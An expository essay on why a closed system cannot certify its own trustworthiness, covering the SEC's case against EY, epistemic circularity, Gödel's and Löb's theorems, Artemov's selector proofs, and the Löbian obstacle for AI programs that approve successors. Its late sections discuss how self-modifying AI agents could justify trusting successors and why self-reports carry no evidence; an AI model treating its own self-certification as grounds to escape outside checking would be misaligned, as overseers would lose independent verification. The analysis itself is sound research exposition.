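# Why a closed system cannot certify its own trustworthiness: results from logic, cryptography and distributed systems, and their bearing on collusion among governors

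## What it means for a system to vouch for itself

Self-certification is a system's own statement or proof that it is sound or honest. Philosophers have argued about its worth for centuries, and since the 1930s logicians, cryptographers and computer scientists have proved theorems about its limits. The basic difficulty is clear without these theorems. Suppose someone asks an auditor whether he is honest. An honest auditor says yes, and so does a crooked one, because admitting the truth would lose him his clients. The person asking therefore learns nothing from the answer. Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, made a similar comparison. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, he thought that trying to prove by reasoning that human reasoning is reliable was as ridiculous as trying to find out whether a man is honest by asking him.

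Regulators do ask real auditors questions of this sort. In June 2019 the enforcement division of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked the audit firm EY what complaints it had received about cheating on its training exams. On the same day, EY received a tip that one of its audit professionals had shared an answer key to an ethics exam. In a reply dated 20 June, EY indicated that it had no current issues with cheating. The SEC found in its 2022 order that EY never corrected this reply, and EY admitted it. The SEC fined EY $100 million and required it to retain two independent consultants.

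The case is more complicated than the parable. Peirce (2022), an SEC commissioner, pointed out that EY opened an internal investigation after the tip, confirmed cheating in multiple offices, and nine months later reported the results to its primary regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which passed them to the SEC. EY's admission was much better evidence than its favourable statements about itself, because firms seldom confess to misconduct that did not occur.

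### The vocabulary

A closed system is one whose own parts produce or relay every piece of evidence about its trustworthiness. EY is closed to a regulator who can only write letters to it, but not to one who can interview staff or read the exam logs. Size makes no difference, so ten auditors who vouch for one another still form a closed system if outsiders see only what the ten choose to publish.

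A trust anchor is something that a system accepts without checking, such as a key, a small program, a chip or an axiom. A governor is a person, program or AI system whose job is to check and restrain others, such as a bank's auditor or a program that scans other programs for viruses. Collusion is coordination among governors, or between governors and those they check, to pass what they should stop. A checker is sound if whatever it passes is correct, and a logical theory is sound if whatever it proves is true.

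Three tools from cryptography also come up often. One is the hash, a short string of fixed length that a public algorithm computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash under a good modern algorithm, so people use the hash as the file's fingerprint.

A public key is one of two numbers that a computer generates as a pair. The owner publishes it and keeps the other, the private key, secret. In a good scheme, nobody knows a practical way to work out the private key from the public one.

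A digital signature is a number that the holder of a private key computes from the key and a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature against the message. A valid signature is strong evidence that someone with the private key signed exactly this text, but it is not evidence that the text is true.

A corrupt machine with its own private key can sign the sentence "I am sound" just as validly as a sound machine can.

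### What a favourable report is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the auditor's case exact. It is simplest in odds. Someone who gives a system a 0.90 probability of being sound, and 0.10 of being corrupt, holds odds of 9 to 1 that it is sound. The rule multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the system is sound divided by its probability if the system is corrupt:

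new odds = old odds × P(evidence | sound) / P(evidence | corrupt)

If sound and corrupt systems both always report "I am sound", both probabilities are 1, and so is their ratio. The odds stay at 9 to 1 and the probability at 0.90. Asking again changes nothing, since each new answer multiplies the odds by 1. A longer answer, or one with a signature and supporting documents, doesn't help either if a corrupt system could produce it just as easily.

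Now suppose an outsider runs a test that sound systems always pass and corrupt ones fail half the time. A pass is twice as likely from a sound system as from a corrupt one, so it doubles the odds that the system is sound to 18 to 1, a probability of 18/19, or about 0.947. Passing a second such test whose outcome is independent of the first would raise the probability to 36/37, about 0.973. But if the second test merely repeats the first, and a corrupt system passes because the test doesn't cover its flaw, the second pass adds nothing.

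A pass can raise confidence in the system only because a fail would have lowered it. Before the test, the chance of a pass is 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95, and a pass would raise the probability of soundness to 18/19. A fail, which has the remaining chance of 0.05, would reduce that probability to zero. The average over the two outcomes is 0.95 × 18/19 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.90, the same as before the test, so nobody can expect in advance that a test will raise their confidence. The auditor's yes carried no risk of lowering confidence, so it could not raise it either.

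The ratio is exactly 1 if we assume that a corrupt system always gives the favourable answer. That assumption is reasonable for a system that lies competently, but poor for one that is malfunctioning because of, say, a loose wire.

### The gauge that checks itself

Most self-certification involves more than a bare assertion of trustworthiness. A system can offer a track record, which looks like evidence. Jonathan Vogel published the standard counterexample in 2000, and *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?* (Barnett 2013) presents a version set over ten days. Roxanne's car has a fuel gauge that happens to be reliable, though she has no reason to think so and no other way to find out how much fuel she has. On the first day the gauge reads full. She therefore believes that the tank is full, compares this belief with the reading, and notes that the gauge was right. On the second day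 it reads a quarter, and she reasons the same way. By the tenth day she has a flawless record and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

In 2002 Stewart Cohen, another philosopher, discussed the broader problem, which he called easy knowledge. In his example, which *Does Suppositional Reasoning Solve the Bootstrapping Problem?* lays out step by step, a viewer sees a card that looks red, concludes that it is red, and then concludes that it is the colour it looks. She does the same with the rest of the pack and concludes that her colour vision is reliable.

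Something has gone wrong, but the jump from ten days to a general rule does not seem to be the mistake, since ten real matches would be excellent evidence. If the gauge has five possible readings, as Barnett supposes, one that pointed at random would be right ten days running about once in ten million times. Titelbaum's *Tell Me You Love Me* removes the jump. Suppose Roxanne knows beforehand that her gauge is either always right or always wrong. If she then accepts a single reading without checking it, she can "prove" that the gauge is always right without generalising.

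The fault lies earlier, in how Roxanne made her record. It has one column for the gauge's reading and one for the contents of the tank, and she filled in the second from the first. A broken gauge would have given her the same ten matches. Despite the longer record, the likelihood ratio is therefore 1, as it was for the auditor.

Titelbaum says the problem is that she has run a "no-lose investigation", which he defines by three conditions. The investigator has no justification for a claim beforehand, she knows that the investigation will not justify its denial, and she knows that if the claim is true, the investigation will justify it. He argues that no correct theory of justification allows this, setting aside oddities such as memory loss. He illustrates the point with a king who has heard that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester, on pain of death, to spend the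 evening describing his conquests, truthfully if he has any and with convincing inventions if he has none. The jester is a ladies' man and every story is true, but the king has still learned nothing about whether the rumor is true, because his order ensured that he would hear such stories either way.

A dipstick would solve Roxanne's problem by giving her a second set of readings that did not come from the gauge and could disagree with it. Titelbaum remarks that philosophers who recommend such independent checks say very little about what "independent" means. This omission matters because a dipstick marked by reading off the gauge would always agree with it, and so would be useless as a check.

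### How bad is the circle?

Roxanne's mistake is called epistemic circularity, a name that comes from the philosopher William Alston. An argument is epistemically circular when it supports the reliability of a source with premises that come from that same source. The conclusion need not appear among the premises, so a logician could find nothing wrong with the argument. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston 1986) uses sense perception as its main example. If someone checked a large sample of perceptual beliefs and found that 97% were true, they would have done the checking by looking. Using a photographic record would only delay the problem, since someone has to look at the photographs.

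Alston held that if people may trust their senses without first proving them reliable, the premises of the track-record argument are justified and so can justify its conclusion. But the argument cannot give someone who truly doubts the source a reason to stop doubting, because that person has no reason to accept the premises. In later work, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, he called this defence "a stone instead of bread", because if crystal-ball gazing happened to be reliable, its own record could vindicate it too.

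In deciding whether to rely on a system, the concession matters more than the verdict, because a regulator, or anyone else who can accept or reject the system, starts out doubting it. An argument that works only for people who already trust the source is no use to them.

There is a serious reply. Some self-checks could have come out badly, and those carry some evidence when they come out well. Keith DeRose made the point in defence of Descartes, who had used reason to vindicate reason: a faculty that one turns on itself might turn out to be unreliable, so it means something if it does not. Alvin Goldman observed that eyesight which failed at random would produce a mass of contradictory beliefs, and people would notice. Even Roxanne's gauge might give itself away by jumping from empty to full while the car stood in a locked garage. (Titelbaum closes this loophole by having her brother drive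 the car or partly refill it each day, so that no pattern in the readings can help her.)

Barnett quantifies the reply with an island of knights, who always answer correctly, and fools, who answer at random. A visitor gives a stranger an even chance of being a knight and asks him whether he is one. A knight certainly says yes and a fool says yes half the time, so a yes raises the probability from 1/2 to 2/3, which makes it evidence, though weaker than it looks. A no proves that he is a fool, since no knight would give that answer. If the visitor instead asks the stranger whether another islander is a knight, and gives each an even chance of being one, a yes raises the probability that the other is a knight to 3/4. The stranger's yes about himself is weaker evidence because a fool can be wrong about himself only by calling himself a knight, while he can also be wrong about others by calling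 a knight a fool.

Then Barnett adds knaves, who always answer incorrectly. If knights, fools and knaves are equally likely at first, then after the stranger claims to be a knight, the probabilities are 2/5 for a knight, 1/5 for a fool and 2/5 for a knave. The visitor has learned that the stranger is probably not a fool, but she should still expect him to be right half the time, because knaves claim to be knights as regularly as knights do.

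It seems right to draw the line between accidents and faults that control the system's report on itself. Self-checks are worth having against accidents. For example, a computer that tests its own memory at start-up will catch many faulty chips. But it will not catch an intruder who has rewritten the test, and DeRose's point does not hold for faults of that kind.

Not every source can have independent support for its reliability before anyone relies on it. That support comes from another source, which needs support too, and the supply of sources is finite, so the chain eventually runs in a circle or stops at something nobody has checked. A rule requiring such support would stop Roxanne's reasoning at the first step, but nobody could follow it for every source. Philosophers call this the problem of the criterion, which goes back to the ancient sceptics. Wittgenstein accepted that the chain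 stops: "If I want the door to turn, the hinges must stay put." The usual objection, also raised in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that this shows why people must take some things for granted, not that those things are true.

A trust anchor is a hinge in this sense, so the objection applies fully to it. Engineers still use anchors because a chip or a short program is small enough for outsiders to examine by other means, while the whole system that rests on it is too large.

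### Three different limits

People often conflate several claims when they say that a system cannot certify itself. The auditor and the gauge illustrate one of them, that a self-report carries no information because a corrupt system can produce the same report as a sound one. Ken Thompson's compiler is another example. It planted a back door in other software while its own source code looked clean, so a reader would see the same code whether or not the compiler was corrupt. The remedy is evidence that a corrupt system would have trouble producing.

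A system may also be unable to prove a true statement about itself. The best-known example is Gödel's second theorem, which shows that a consistent theory containing enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. This limit doesn't come from dishonesty or a defect. The auditor could at least claim to be trustworthy, whereas the theory contains no proof that it is consistent. A stronger theory can prove that the first is consistent, but the proof is only convincing to someone who already accepts the stronger theory.

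Other systems come with a proof that they work, but the proof rests on an assumption that the system cannot check. A group of computers that exchange unsigned messages can reach agreement despite faulty members only if fewer than a third of them are faulty. Whether a given group meets this condition depends on who built the machines and who has broken into them, and the members cannot find out by exchanging more messages. If too many are faulty, the others may reach conflicting decisions even though each follows its instructions and records a success.

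## Why a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency

In the 1920s the German mathematician David Hilbert set out to prove that the axioms of mathematics could never lead to a contradiction. He hoped to do it with elementary reasoning about finite strings of symbols, which hardly anyone doubted. In 1931 Kurt Gödel published his second incompleteness theorem, which was an obstacle to this plan. Under the theorem, a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency if it contains enough arithmetic and a machine could list its axioms.

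A theory is a set of axioms, which a mechanical procedure must be able to list, together with rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of lines, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule. If the axioms did not have to be listable, one could take every truth of arithmetic as an axiom, and there would be no general way to tell whether a given line of a proof was an axiom.

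The usual example of a theory with enough arithmetic is Peano arithmetic, or PA. It has a few axioms for adding and multiplying the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, and an induction axiom for each property that its language can express, so it has infinitely many axioms. The induction axiom for a property states that if 0 has the property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, the standard proofs of the second theorem need induction only for simple properties. The theorem also applies to ZFC, the set theory in which mathematicians can formalise nearly all of their work, because arithmetic can be translated into it.

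### How arithmetic can describe proofs

PA is about numbers, but it can also express statements about proofs. Gödel showed this by giving every formula and proof a code number, much as a computer stores text as a string of digits. Checking whether a number codes a correct proof is then a calculation, and PA can carry out any calculation.

Arithmetic has a formula that means "some number codes a T-proof of φ", and logicians abbreviate it as □φ. The symbol ⊥ stands for the false statement 0 = 1, ¬ for "not", → for "if … then" and ↔ for "exactly when". The consistency of T becomes the sentence ¬□⊥, abbreviated Con(T), which means that no number codes a T-proof of 0 = 1.

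Gödel only outlined his proof. Hilbert and Paul Bernays supplied the missing steps in a textbook of 1939, and Martin Löb later streamlined them into three properties of □, the derivability conditions:

- D1: if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- D2: T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- D3: T proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because a proof of φ has a code number, and T can check by calculation that this number codes a proof of φ. D2 holds because anyone with a proof of "if φ then ψ" and a proof of φ can join them and add ψ as a last line. D3 requires T itself to prove D1, which the lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* put at about a dozen pages of tedious work.

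### The proof

Gödel's argument needs a sentence G for which T proves G ↔ ¬□G, meaning that G is true exactly when T does not prove it.

One can build such a sentence from ordinary parts. Some formulas have a blank, x, where a number can go. Let B(x) be the formula "if you take the formula whose code is x and put the number x in its blank, the resulting sentence has no T-proof". Let b be the code of B, and let G be the sentence you get by putting b in the blank of B. G is about the sentence that results from putting b in the blank of the formula whose code is b. That formula is B, so the sentence is G itself.

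T proves each of the following lines.

1. G → ¬□G. This is half of G ↔ ¬□G.
2. G → (□G → ⊥). This is line 1 again, since "not □G" amounts to "□G leads to a contradiction".
3. □(G → (□G → ⊥)). T has just proved line 2, so D1 applies.
4. □G → □(□G → ⊥). This follows from line 3 by D2.
5. □G → (□□G → □⊥). This follows from line 4 by D2 again.
6. □G → □□G. This is D3.
7. □G → □⊥. Given □G, line 6 supplies the □□G that line 5 asks for.
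8. ¬□⊥ → ¬□G. This is line 7 turned round.
9. Con(T) → G. The left side of line 8 is Con(T), and its right side gives G by the other half of G ↔ ¬□G.

Now suppose T proves Con(T). By line 9 it proves G, so by D1 it proves □G. But from G and line 1 it also proves ¬□G, so T is inconsistent. Therefore, a consistent T cannot prove Con(T).

### What a self-proof would be worth

Gödel's theorem rules out a proof that would not have been evidence of consistency anyway, because an inconsistent theory proves every statement, including its own consistency. If it proves both φ and ¬φ, then from φ it can derive "φ or ψ" for any statement ψ, and from that and ¬φ it can derive ψ. Even if every consistent theory could prove its own consistency, inconsistent theories would prove theirs too, so the proof would have a likelihood ratio of 1, like the auditor's yes.

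A theory that meets Gödel's conditions other than consistency proves its own consistency if and only if it is inconsistent. A proof of Con(PA) in PA would therefore show that PA is inconsistent.

A consistent theory can prove, falsely, that it is inconsistent, so even an unfavourable self-report can mislead, though such reports are usually better evidence, as EY's admission was. Let PA* be PA with the added axiom ¬Con(PA). If PA is consistent, so is PA*, because a contradiction in PA* would give a proof of Con(PA) in PA. Yet PA* proves that PA is inconsistent, and hence that PA* is too.

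Hilbert wanted to prove the consistency of a large theory such as ZFC using a small theory that everyone trusted. Gödel's theorem rules this out when the small theory is part of the large one. ZFC proves everything that any part of it proves, so if ZFC cannot prove its own consistency, no part of it can prove ZFC's consistency either.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, as popular accounts often do not, that the theorem is only about what a particular theory can derive. It does not rule out some other conclusive argument that the theory is consistent, and mathematicians have such arguments for many theories.

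### Gentzen's induction

Gerhard Gentzen gave such an argument for PA in 1936. It uses the ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first ordinal after all the counting numbers 0, 1, 2, … is ω. Then come ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω · 2, and much later ω², ω^ω and ω^(ω^ω). ε₀ is the first ordinal larger than every such finite tower of powers of ω.

Every descending sequence of ordinals ends after finitely many steps. From ω, for instance, the first step down must be to a natural number. If that number is a billion, at most a billion steps remain.

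Gentzen assigned an ordinal below ε₀ to every proof in PA. He then described a procedure that would turn any proof of a contradiction into another with a smaller ordinal. If PA were inconsistent, repeating the procedure would produce an infinite descending sequence of ordinals, which is impossible, so PA is consistent.

Gentzen's proof assumes that no descending sequence of ordinals below ε₀ is infinite. PA proves the corresponding induction principle for each particular ordinal below ε₀, a classical result of Gentzen's that *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) uses. PA cannot prove the principle for ε₀ itself, because otherwise it could reproduce Gentzen's whole argument and so prove Con(PA).

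Gentzen's assumptions go beyond PA in one respect and fall short of it in another. He needed the long induction, but only for properties that a machine can check, whereas PA assumes ordinary induction for every property it can express. Someone might reasonably find his assumptions easier to accept than PA's, but nobody has to. In 2011 Edward Nelson, a Princeton mathematician who distrusted unrestricted induction, announced a proof that PA was inconsistent. Daniel Tausk and Terence Tao independently found a fatal error and Nelson withdrew the claim, but he still called the consistency of PA an open problem, 75 years after Gentzen's proof was published.

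### Giving up multiplication

Dan Willard, an American computer scientist, took the opposite approach and weakened the theory until Gödel's argument no longer applied. His theories prove their own consistency by taking it as an axiom. The axiom uses the same self-referential device as G and means roughly "no proof from these axioms, including this one, ends in a contradiction".

Such an axiom is easy to write down, but adding it to PA would produce an inconsistent theory, because the enlarged theory would still meet Gödel's conditions on axioms and arithmetic and would prove its own consistency. Willard found theories weak enough to remain consistent with the axiom added, yet still strong enough to be interesting.

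The main thing these systems lack is the guarantee that any two numbers have a product. They can still express that z is the product of x and y, and they prove that any two numbers have a sum. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (Willard, 2011) reports that two of his main examples collapse when this guarantee is added. One of his systems can keep a generalised form of floating-point multiplication, the rounded kind that computers use.

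Gödel's argument depends on multiplication roughly because multiplication makes numbers grow so fast. Doubling 2 a hundred times gives a number with 31 digits, while squaring it a hundred times gives one with more than 10^29 digits. The argument has to handle codes of proofs about codes of proofs, and a theory that cannot prove that large enough numbers exist cannot carry it out.

Willard's examples with total addition are also limited because they prove consistency only for a restricted style of proof called semantic tableaux, in which one cannot prove a lemma once and then use it as a step elsewhere. In PA the restriction would not change which theorems are provable, but theories this weak cannot establish that.

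The self-proof is not evidence of consistency, because an inconsistent theory could have the same axiom. The reason to believe that Willard's theories are consistent is his own argument for their consistency, which he gave in ordinary mathematics, which includes multiplication.

### Choosing another consistency sentence

In 1960 the logician Solomon Feferman showed that the theorem also depends on how the consistency sentence is written. His *Arithmetization of Metamathematics in a General Setting* gives a sentence that PA can prove, even though it seems to express PA's consistency.

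The trick is in the description of the axioms, which takes PA's axioms in order and admits each one only if it is consistent with all the axioms before it. PA easily proves that the admitted axioms never lead to a contradiction, because any proof uses only finitely many of them, and the last of these would not have been admitted if it and its predecessors were inconsistent. If PA is in fact consistent, every axiom is admitted, so the admitted axioms are exactly the axioms of PA.

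A company could guarantee in the same way that all its staff are honest, by counting only honest employees as staff. The guarantee is sound, but it doesn't show whether everyone who works in the building is honest. Likewise, PA cannot prove that all its axioms pass the admission test, since that would give it a proof of Con(PA). A machine cannot apply the test either, because it would have to establish that an endless search for a contradiction will never find one. D3 fails for this notion of provability, so Gödel's proof does not apply to it.

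Grobner (2026) gives a cruder example in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, where a sentence counts as "provable" if it has a proof and is not 0 = 1. Then 0 = 1 is trivially not "provable", whatever the axioms are.

Nobody would accept that as a consistency proof. But the derivability conditions alone do not determine which sentences express consistency. The formula "x codes a sentence", from an exercise in the lecture notes, satisfies all three conditions but has nothing to do with proof. No theory can settle what a formula means, so someone has to judge it.

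### Artemov's claim

Sergei Artemov, a logician at the City University of New York, has argued since *The Provability of Consistency* (2019) that PA can prove its own consistency. He accepts Gödel's theorem but denies that Con(PA) is what Hilbert meant by consistency. Hilbert was concerned with actual proofs, each a finite list of lines with an ordinary number as its code. On this view, consistency is an endless series of sentences, which logicians call a scheme: 0 does not code a proof of 0 = 1, 1 does not code one, 2 does not, and so on. If PA is consistent, each sentence in the scheme can be proved in PA by checking the number it mentions.

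Con(PA) replaces the series with one sentence that begins "for every x". Artemov objects that PA's axioms do not fix what x ranges over. They hold for the ordinary numbers, but also for larger structures with extra elements that come after all the ordinary numbers. In some of these structures, an extra element passes the test for coding a proof of 0 = 1, although it corresponds to no finite list of lines. PA* is consistent because such structures exist. Since PA cannot exclude these elements, Artemov (2025) concludes in *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* that Con(PA) is a stronger condition than consistency.

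He offers a computable function s, the selector, together with a single PA-proof that, for every x, s(x) is a PA-proof that x does not code a proof of 0 = 1. He does not claim that separate checks alone amount to a proof. *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (2024) gives his fullest account.

Given a proof d, the selector measures the complexity of the formulas in d. Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic can define truth for all arithmetical sentences, but for each level of complexity there is one that defines truth up to that level. The selector picks one that covers every formula in d. It then shows that the axioms in d are true and that the rules of inference preserve truth, so every line of d is true. Since 0 = 1 is false, it is not one of the lines.

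More complex proofs need higher levels, so the selector uses more and more of PA's axioms without limit, which is how it avoids Gödel's theorem. Gadsby shows that if some finite set of PA's axioms were enough for all the proofs s(x), PA would also prove the single universal sentence, which here is Con(PA).

One reply to Artemov is that the extra elements affect every universal statement in PA, not just Con(PA). They affect "every number greater than 1 has a prime factor", for example, and mathematicians still take that sentence to mean what it seems to mean. If we read Con(PA) the same way, as a sentence about ordinary numbers, it is true exactly when PA is consistent.

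The philosopher Riki Heck raised a more damaging objection in a mailing-list post of April 2019, which Artemov (2019) answered the next day in *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*. Heck considered the statement that, for every n, T proves that n does not code a T-proof of 0 = 1. A quite weak theory proves this statement for any T that includes basic arithmetic, whether or not T is consistent. If T is inconsistent, it proves everything, including that n does not code such a proof. If T is consistent, no n codes such a proof, and T can confirm this for each n by calculation. The argument works even when T is PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom.

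Artemov replied that this was a misunderstanding, since his paper had considered that statement and rejected it in favour of something else. Heck (2019), under the same title, still held that Artemov's proof was an informal version of a proof of that statement.

Artemov (2026) has since made the difference more explicit in *Provability of Consistency*. He describes a "gerrymandered" selector that follows Heck's reasoning. If x does code a proof of 0 = 1, this selector uses the contradiction to prove that x doesn't. He agrees that it is worthless, and also requires a selector to come from a genuine mathematical argument that proofs in PA preserve truth. He concedes that whether an argument is genuine is an informal judgment, but so is the judgment that Con(PA) expresses consistency and Feferman-style substitutes do not. That seems a fair answer on the question of meaning.

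Artemov's result is less reassuring to someone who doubts PA. Suppose PA were inconsistent and d coded a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov's selector would still run, pick its definition of truth, and return a formally correct PA-proof that d is not a proof of 0 = 1. The proof that the selector always works would also pass inspection. Artemov says that trust in PA reduces to checking one finite certificate, but that certificate would look the same whether or not PA were consistent. He also says, correctly, that the informal argument behind it would fail if PA were inconsistent, but it would fail only because some of PA's axioms would then be false. The doubter would therefore have to believe the axioms before the argument could persuade them.

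Gadsby's paper includes a formal version of this point. PA has a selector proof of the consistency of a theory W exactly when PA proves "if PA is consistent, then W is consistent". If W is PA itself, this condition becomes "if PA is consistent, then PA is consistent", which is trivially true. The result also implies that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA + Con(PA). Gadsby takes no position on whether selector proofs count as proofs of consistency, but notes that logicians have found them useful for comparing theories.

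In the two most recent papers, Grobner and Artemov agree on nearly all of the mathematics but describe it differently. Grobner, who discussed his work with Artemov, extends the method to set theory. His selector picks out the finitely many axioms that a given proof uses and relies on the theory's own proof that those axioms are consistent together. He concludes that selector proofs fall between checking proofs one at a time and proving Con(T), and that they do not challenge Gödel's theorem. Artemov cites this work as an extension of his approach, and calls the thesis that consistency is unprovable "dead as a foundational barrier".

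He adds that refuting it removes a supposed logical obstacle to self-verifying AI. But Gödel's theorem never stopped a program from checking its derivations one by one, and a selector proof gives no new reason to trust the axioms they start from. Someone who doubts PA still needs a reason to believe that what PA proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a theory like PA can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements it already proves.

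## Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

In 1952 the American logician Leon Henkin asked about a sentence H that is true exactly when PA proves it. H is harder to place than Gödel's G, because nothing obvious goes wrong whether it is true and provable or false and unprovable. Löb showed in 1955 that PA proves H. The answer follows from a general theorem about any theory T that contains enough arithmetic for Gödel's argument:

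If T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ.

T proves □H → H by the way H is built, so it proves H.

Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If φ is this conjecture, the formula □φ → φ means that if PA proves the conjecture, then it is true. Anyone who trusts PA will accept that implication, but PA can prove it only if PA can prove the conjecture itself.

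### The proof

The proof uses a sentence ψ, constructed by the same method as G, for which T proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Then, by the derivability conditions D1 to D3, T also proves each of the following lines.

1. ψ → (□ψ → φ). This is half of the equivalence.
2. □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)). This is D1 applied to line 1.
3. □ψ → □(□ψ → φ). This follows from line 2 by D2.
4. □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ). This follows from line 3 by D2 again.
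5. □ψ → □φ. D3 turns □ψ into the □□ψ that line 4 asks for.
6. □ψ → φ. This combines line 5 with the assumption □φ → φ.
7. ψ. Line 6 is the right-hand side of the equivalence.
8. □ψ. This is D1 applied to line 7.
9. φ. This follows from lines 6 and 8.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case where φ is the contradiction ⊥. The assumption becomes □⊥ → ⊥, which is another way of writing ¬□⊥, or Con(T). So if T proves Con(T), it proves ⊥.

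Löb's theorem also means that no consistent theory of this kind can include the general rule that whatever it proves is true. If it had □φ → φ as an axiom for every φ, with □ meaning provability in the theory including these new axioms, it would prove every φ, including 0 = 1. A theory can safely include the rule for a weaker theory. If PA is sound, so is PA with added axioms stating that whatever PA proves is true. But the enlarged theory proves more than PA, and its new axioms do not cover the additional theorems.

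*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) expresses this in terms of trust. One proof system trusts another about φ if it proves "if the other system proves φ, then φ is true". By Löb's theorem, a system can trust itself about φ only when it can already prove φ, which makes the trust redundant.

The problem also arises outside arithmetic, in logics that economists, computer scientists and philosophers use, where □φ means that someone knows or believes φ. Logics of knowledge normally have the axiom □φ → φ, since nobody can know a falsehood. Logics of belief often have the weaker axiom ¬□⊥, which says that nobody believes a contradiction. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard versions of both become inconsistent once they contain self-referential sentences such as ψ, and proposes two replacements.

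### A program that builds its successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and Marcello Herreshoff applied the theorem to programs that build other programs. "Tiling" refers to a repeating pattern in which each program approves a successor much like itself, with similar goals.

Suppose a program runs a dam. It opens a gate only if it has a proof in T that doing so is safe, meaning that the town downstream will not flood. Its engineers offer it a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same theory. Switching on the successor is also an action, so the first program needs a proof in T that this is safe. It might try to reason as follows.

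1. The successor opens a gate only if it has found a proof in T that opening the gate is safe. The first program can establish this by reading the successor's code.
2. If T proves that opening the gate is safe, then opening it is safe.
3. Therefore, the successor opens a gate only if opening it is safe.

The second step is □φ → φ, where φ is "opening this gate is safe". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this implication only for gates it can already prove safe. The first program would therefore have to work through the successor's possible decisions in advance, which would leave little point in having a successor.

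If T is sound, every gate the successor opens is safe. The engineers can see this, but the first program cannot prove it because it has only T to reason with. For the same reason, it cannot prove that its own future decisions are safe. As Demski and Garrabrant point out in *Embedded Agency* (2019), an agent that is part of the world it reasons about has no special access to its future self, which is another part of its environment.

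Checking every decision in advance is least realistic when the successor is more capable. Someone who could predict a chess champion's every move could play as well as the champion. Trust in a better player therefore has to rest on general facts about how she chooses her moves. In a 2015 paper, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, Soares and Fallenstein's research agenda for MIRI, also has a section on it.

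### A chain that runs out

One way round the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA, let T₁ be PA plus axioms stating that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same for T₁, and so on. A program that reasons in T₁₀₀ can prove that a successor limited to T₉₉ will open only safe gates, and that successor can approve one limited to T₉₈.

The hundredth successor has only T₀ and cannot approve another in this way. If the program had to approve its own continued operation once a second, it would reach T₀ in under two minutes. Its descendants also become weaker reasoners, although self-improvement is meant to make them stronger.

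Starting from an infinite level only postpones the end. Let T_ω combine the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on. A program using T_ω must choose a successor at some finite level n. That level can be arbitrarily high, but the chain then has at most n steps left. Gentzen's descending ordinals end for the same reason.

### The procrastination paradox

An endless chain of theories would solve this if each could prove the next one sound. According to Weaver's *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to construct an infinite sequence of agents in which each can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power.

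Such constructions need care, because an endless chain of full trust leads to false beliefs. Yudkowsky wrote up the relevant theorem at a MIRI workshop in December 2013 and credited it to Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong. It applies to any infinite series of theories in which each extends PA and proves the next one sound. These theories have only nonstandard models, the structures with extra elements that Artemov invoked against Con(PA), so each theory proves something false about the ordinary numbers.

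A button shows how this happens. Suppose that programs 1, 2, 3, … take turns, and that it matters only that one of them eventually presses the button. Program n uses theory Tₙ, where these theories now form an endless chain of trust. It presses the button unless Tₙ proves that a later program will. (No real machine could finish checking whether such a proof exists, but the rule is still well defined.)

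Tₙ can prove that a program after n will press the button, by considering program n + 1. Either program n + 1 presses it or, by that program's rule, Tₙ₊₁ proves that a still later program will. Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound, so it can conclude in the second case too that a later program will press the button. Program n therefore leaves the button alone. The same reasoning applies to every n, so no program ever presses the button, although every theory in the series proves that a later program will.

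The finite chain avoids this because its last program has no successor to leave the job to. The chain's finite length is its main drawback, but it also keeps the chain's theories sound.

### Proving that a proof will exist

*Working through a small tiling result* (Payor, 2025) keeps a single theory but weakens what the first program must prove. The program has to prove that proofs of the safety of its successor's actions will exist, rather than that the actions will be safe. Payor notes that somebody had suggested the idea 13 years earlier.

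In the dam example, the first program can easily do this because the successor opens a gate only when it has found such a proof. But T still can't derive "the gate is safe" from "a proof exists". An engineer who believes that T is sound can make that inference, and her belief then serves as the trust anchor. The program would approve the successor just as readily if T were inconsistent, so its approval gives her no evidence that T is sound.

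### Probabilities instead of proofs

Löb's theorem need not hold for someone who reasons with probabilities. Suppose □φ meant "the reasoner gives φ a probability of at least 0.99". Then D2, which the proof of Löb's theorem uses twice, would fail, because a reasoner can consistently give 0.99 to both φ and φ → ψ but only 0.98 to ψ. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) credits Armstrong with observing in 2013 that the theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning.

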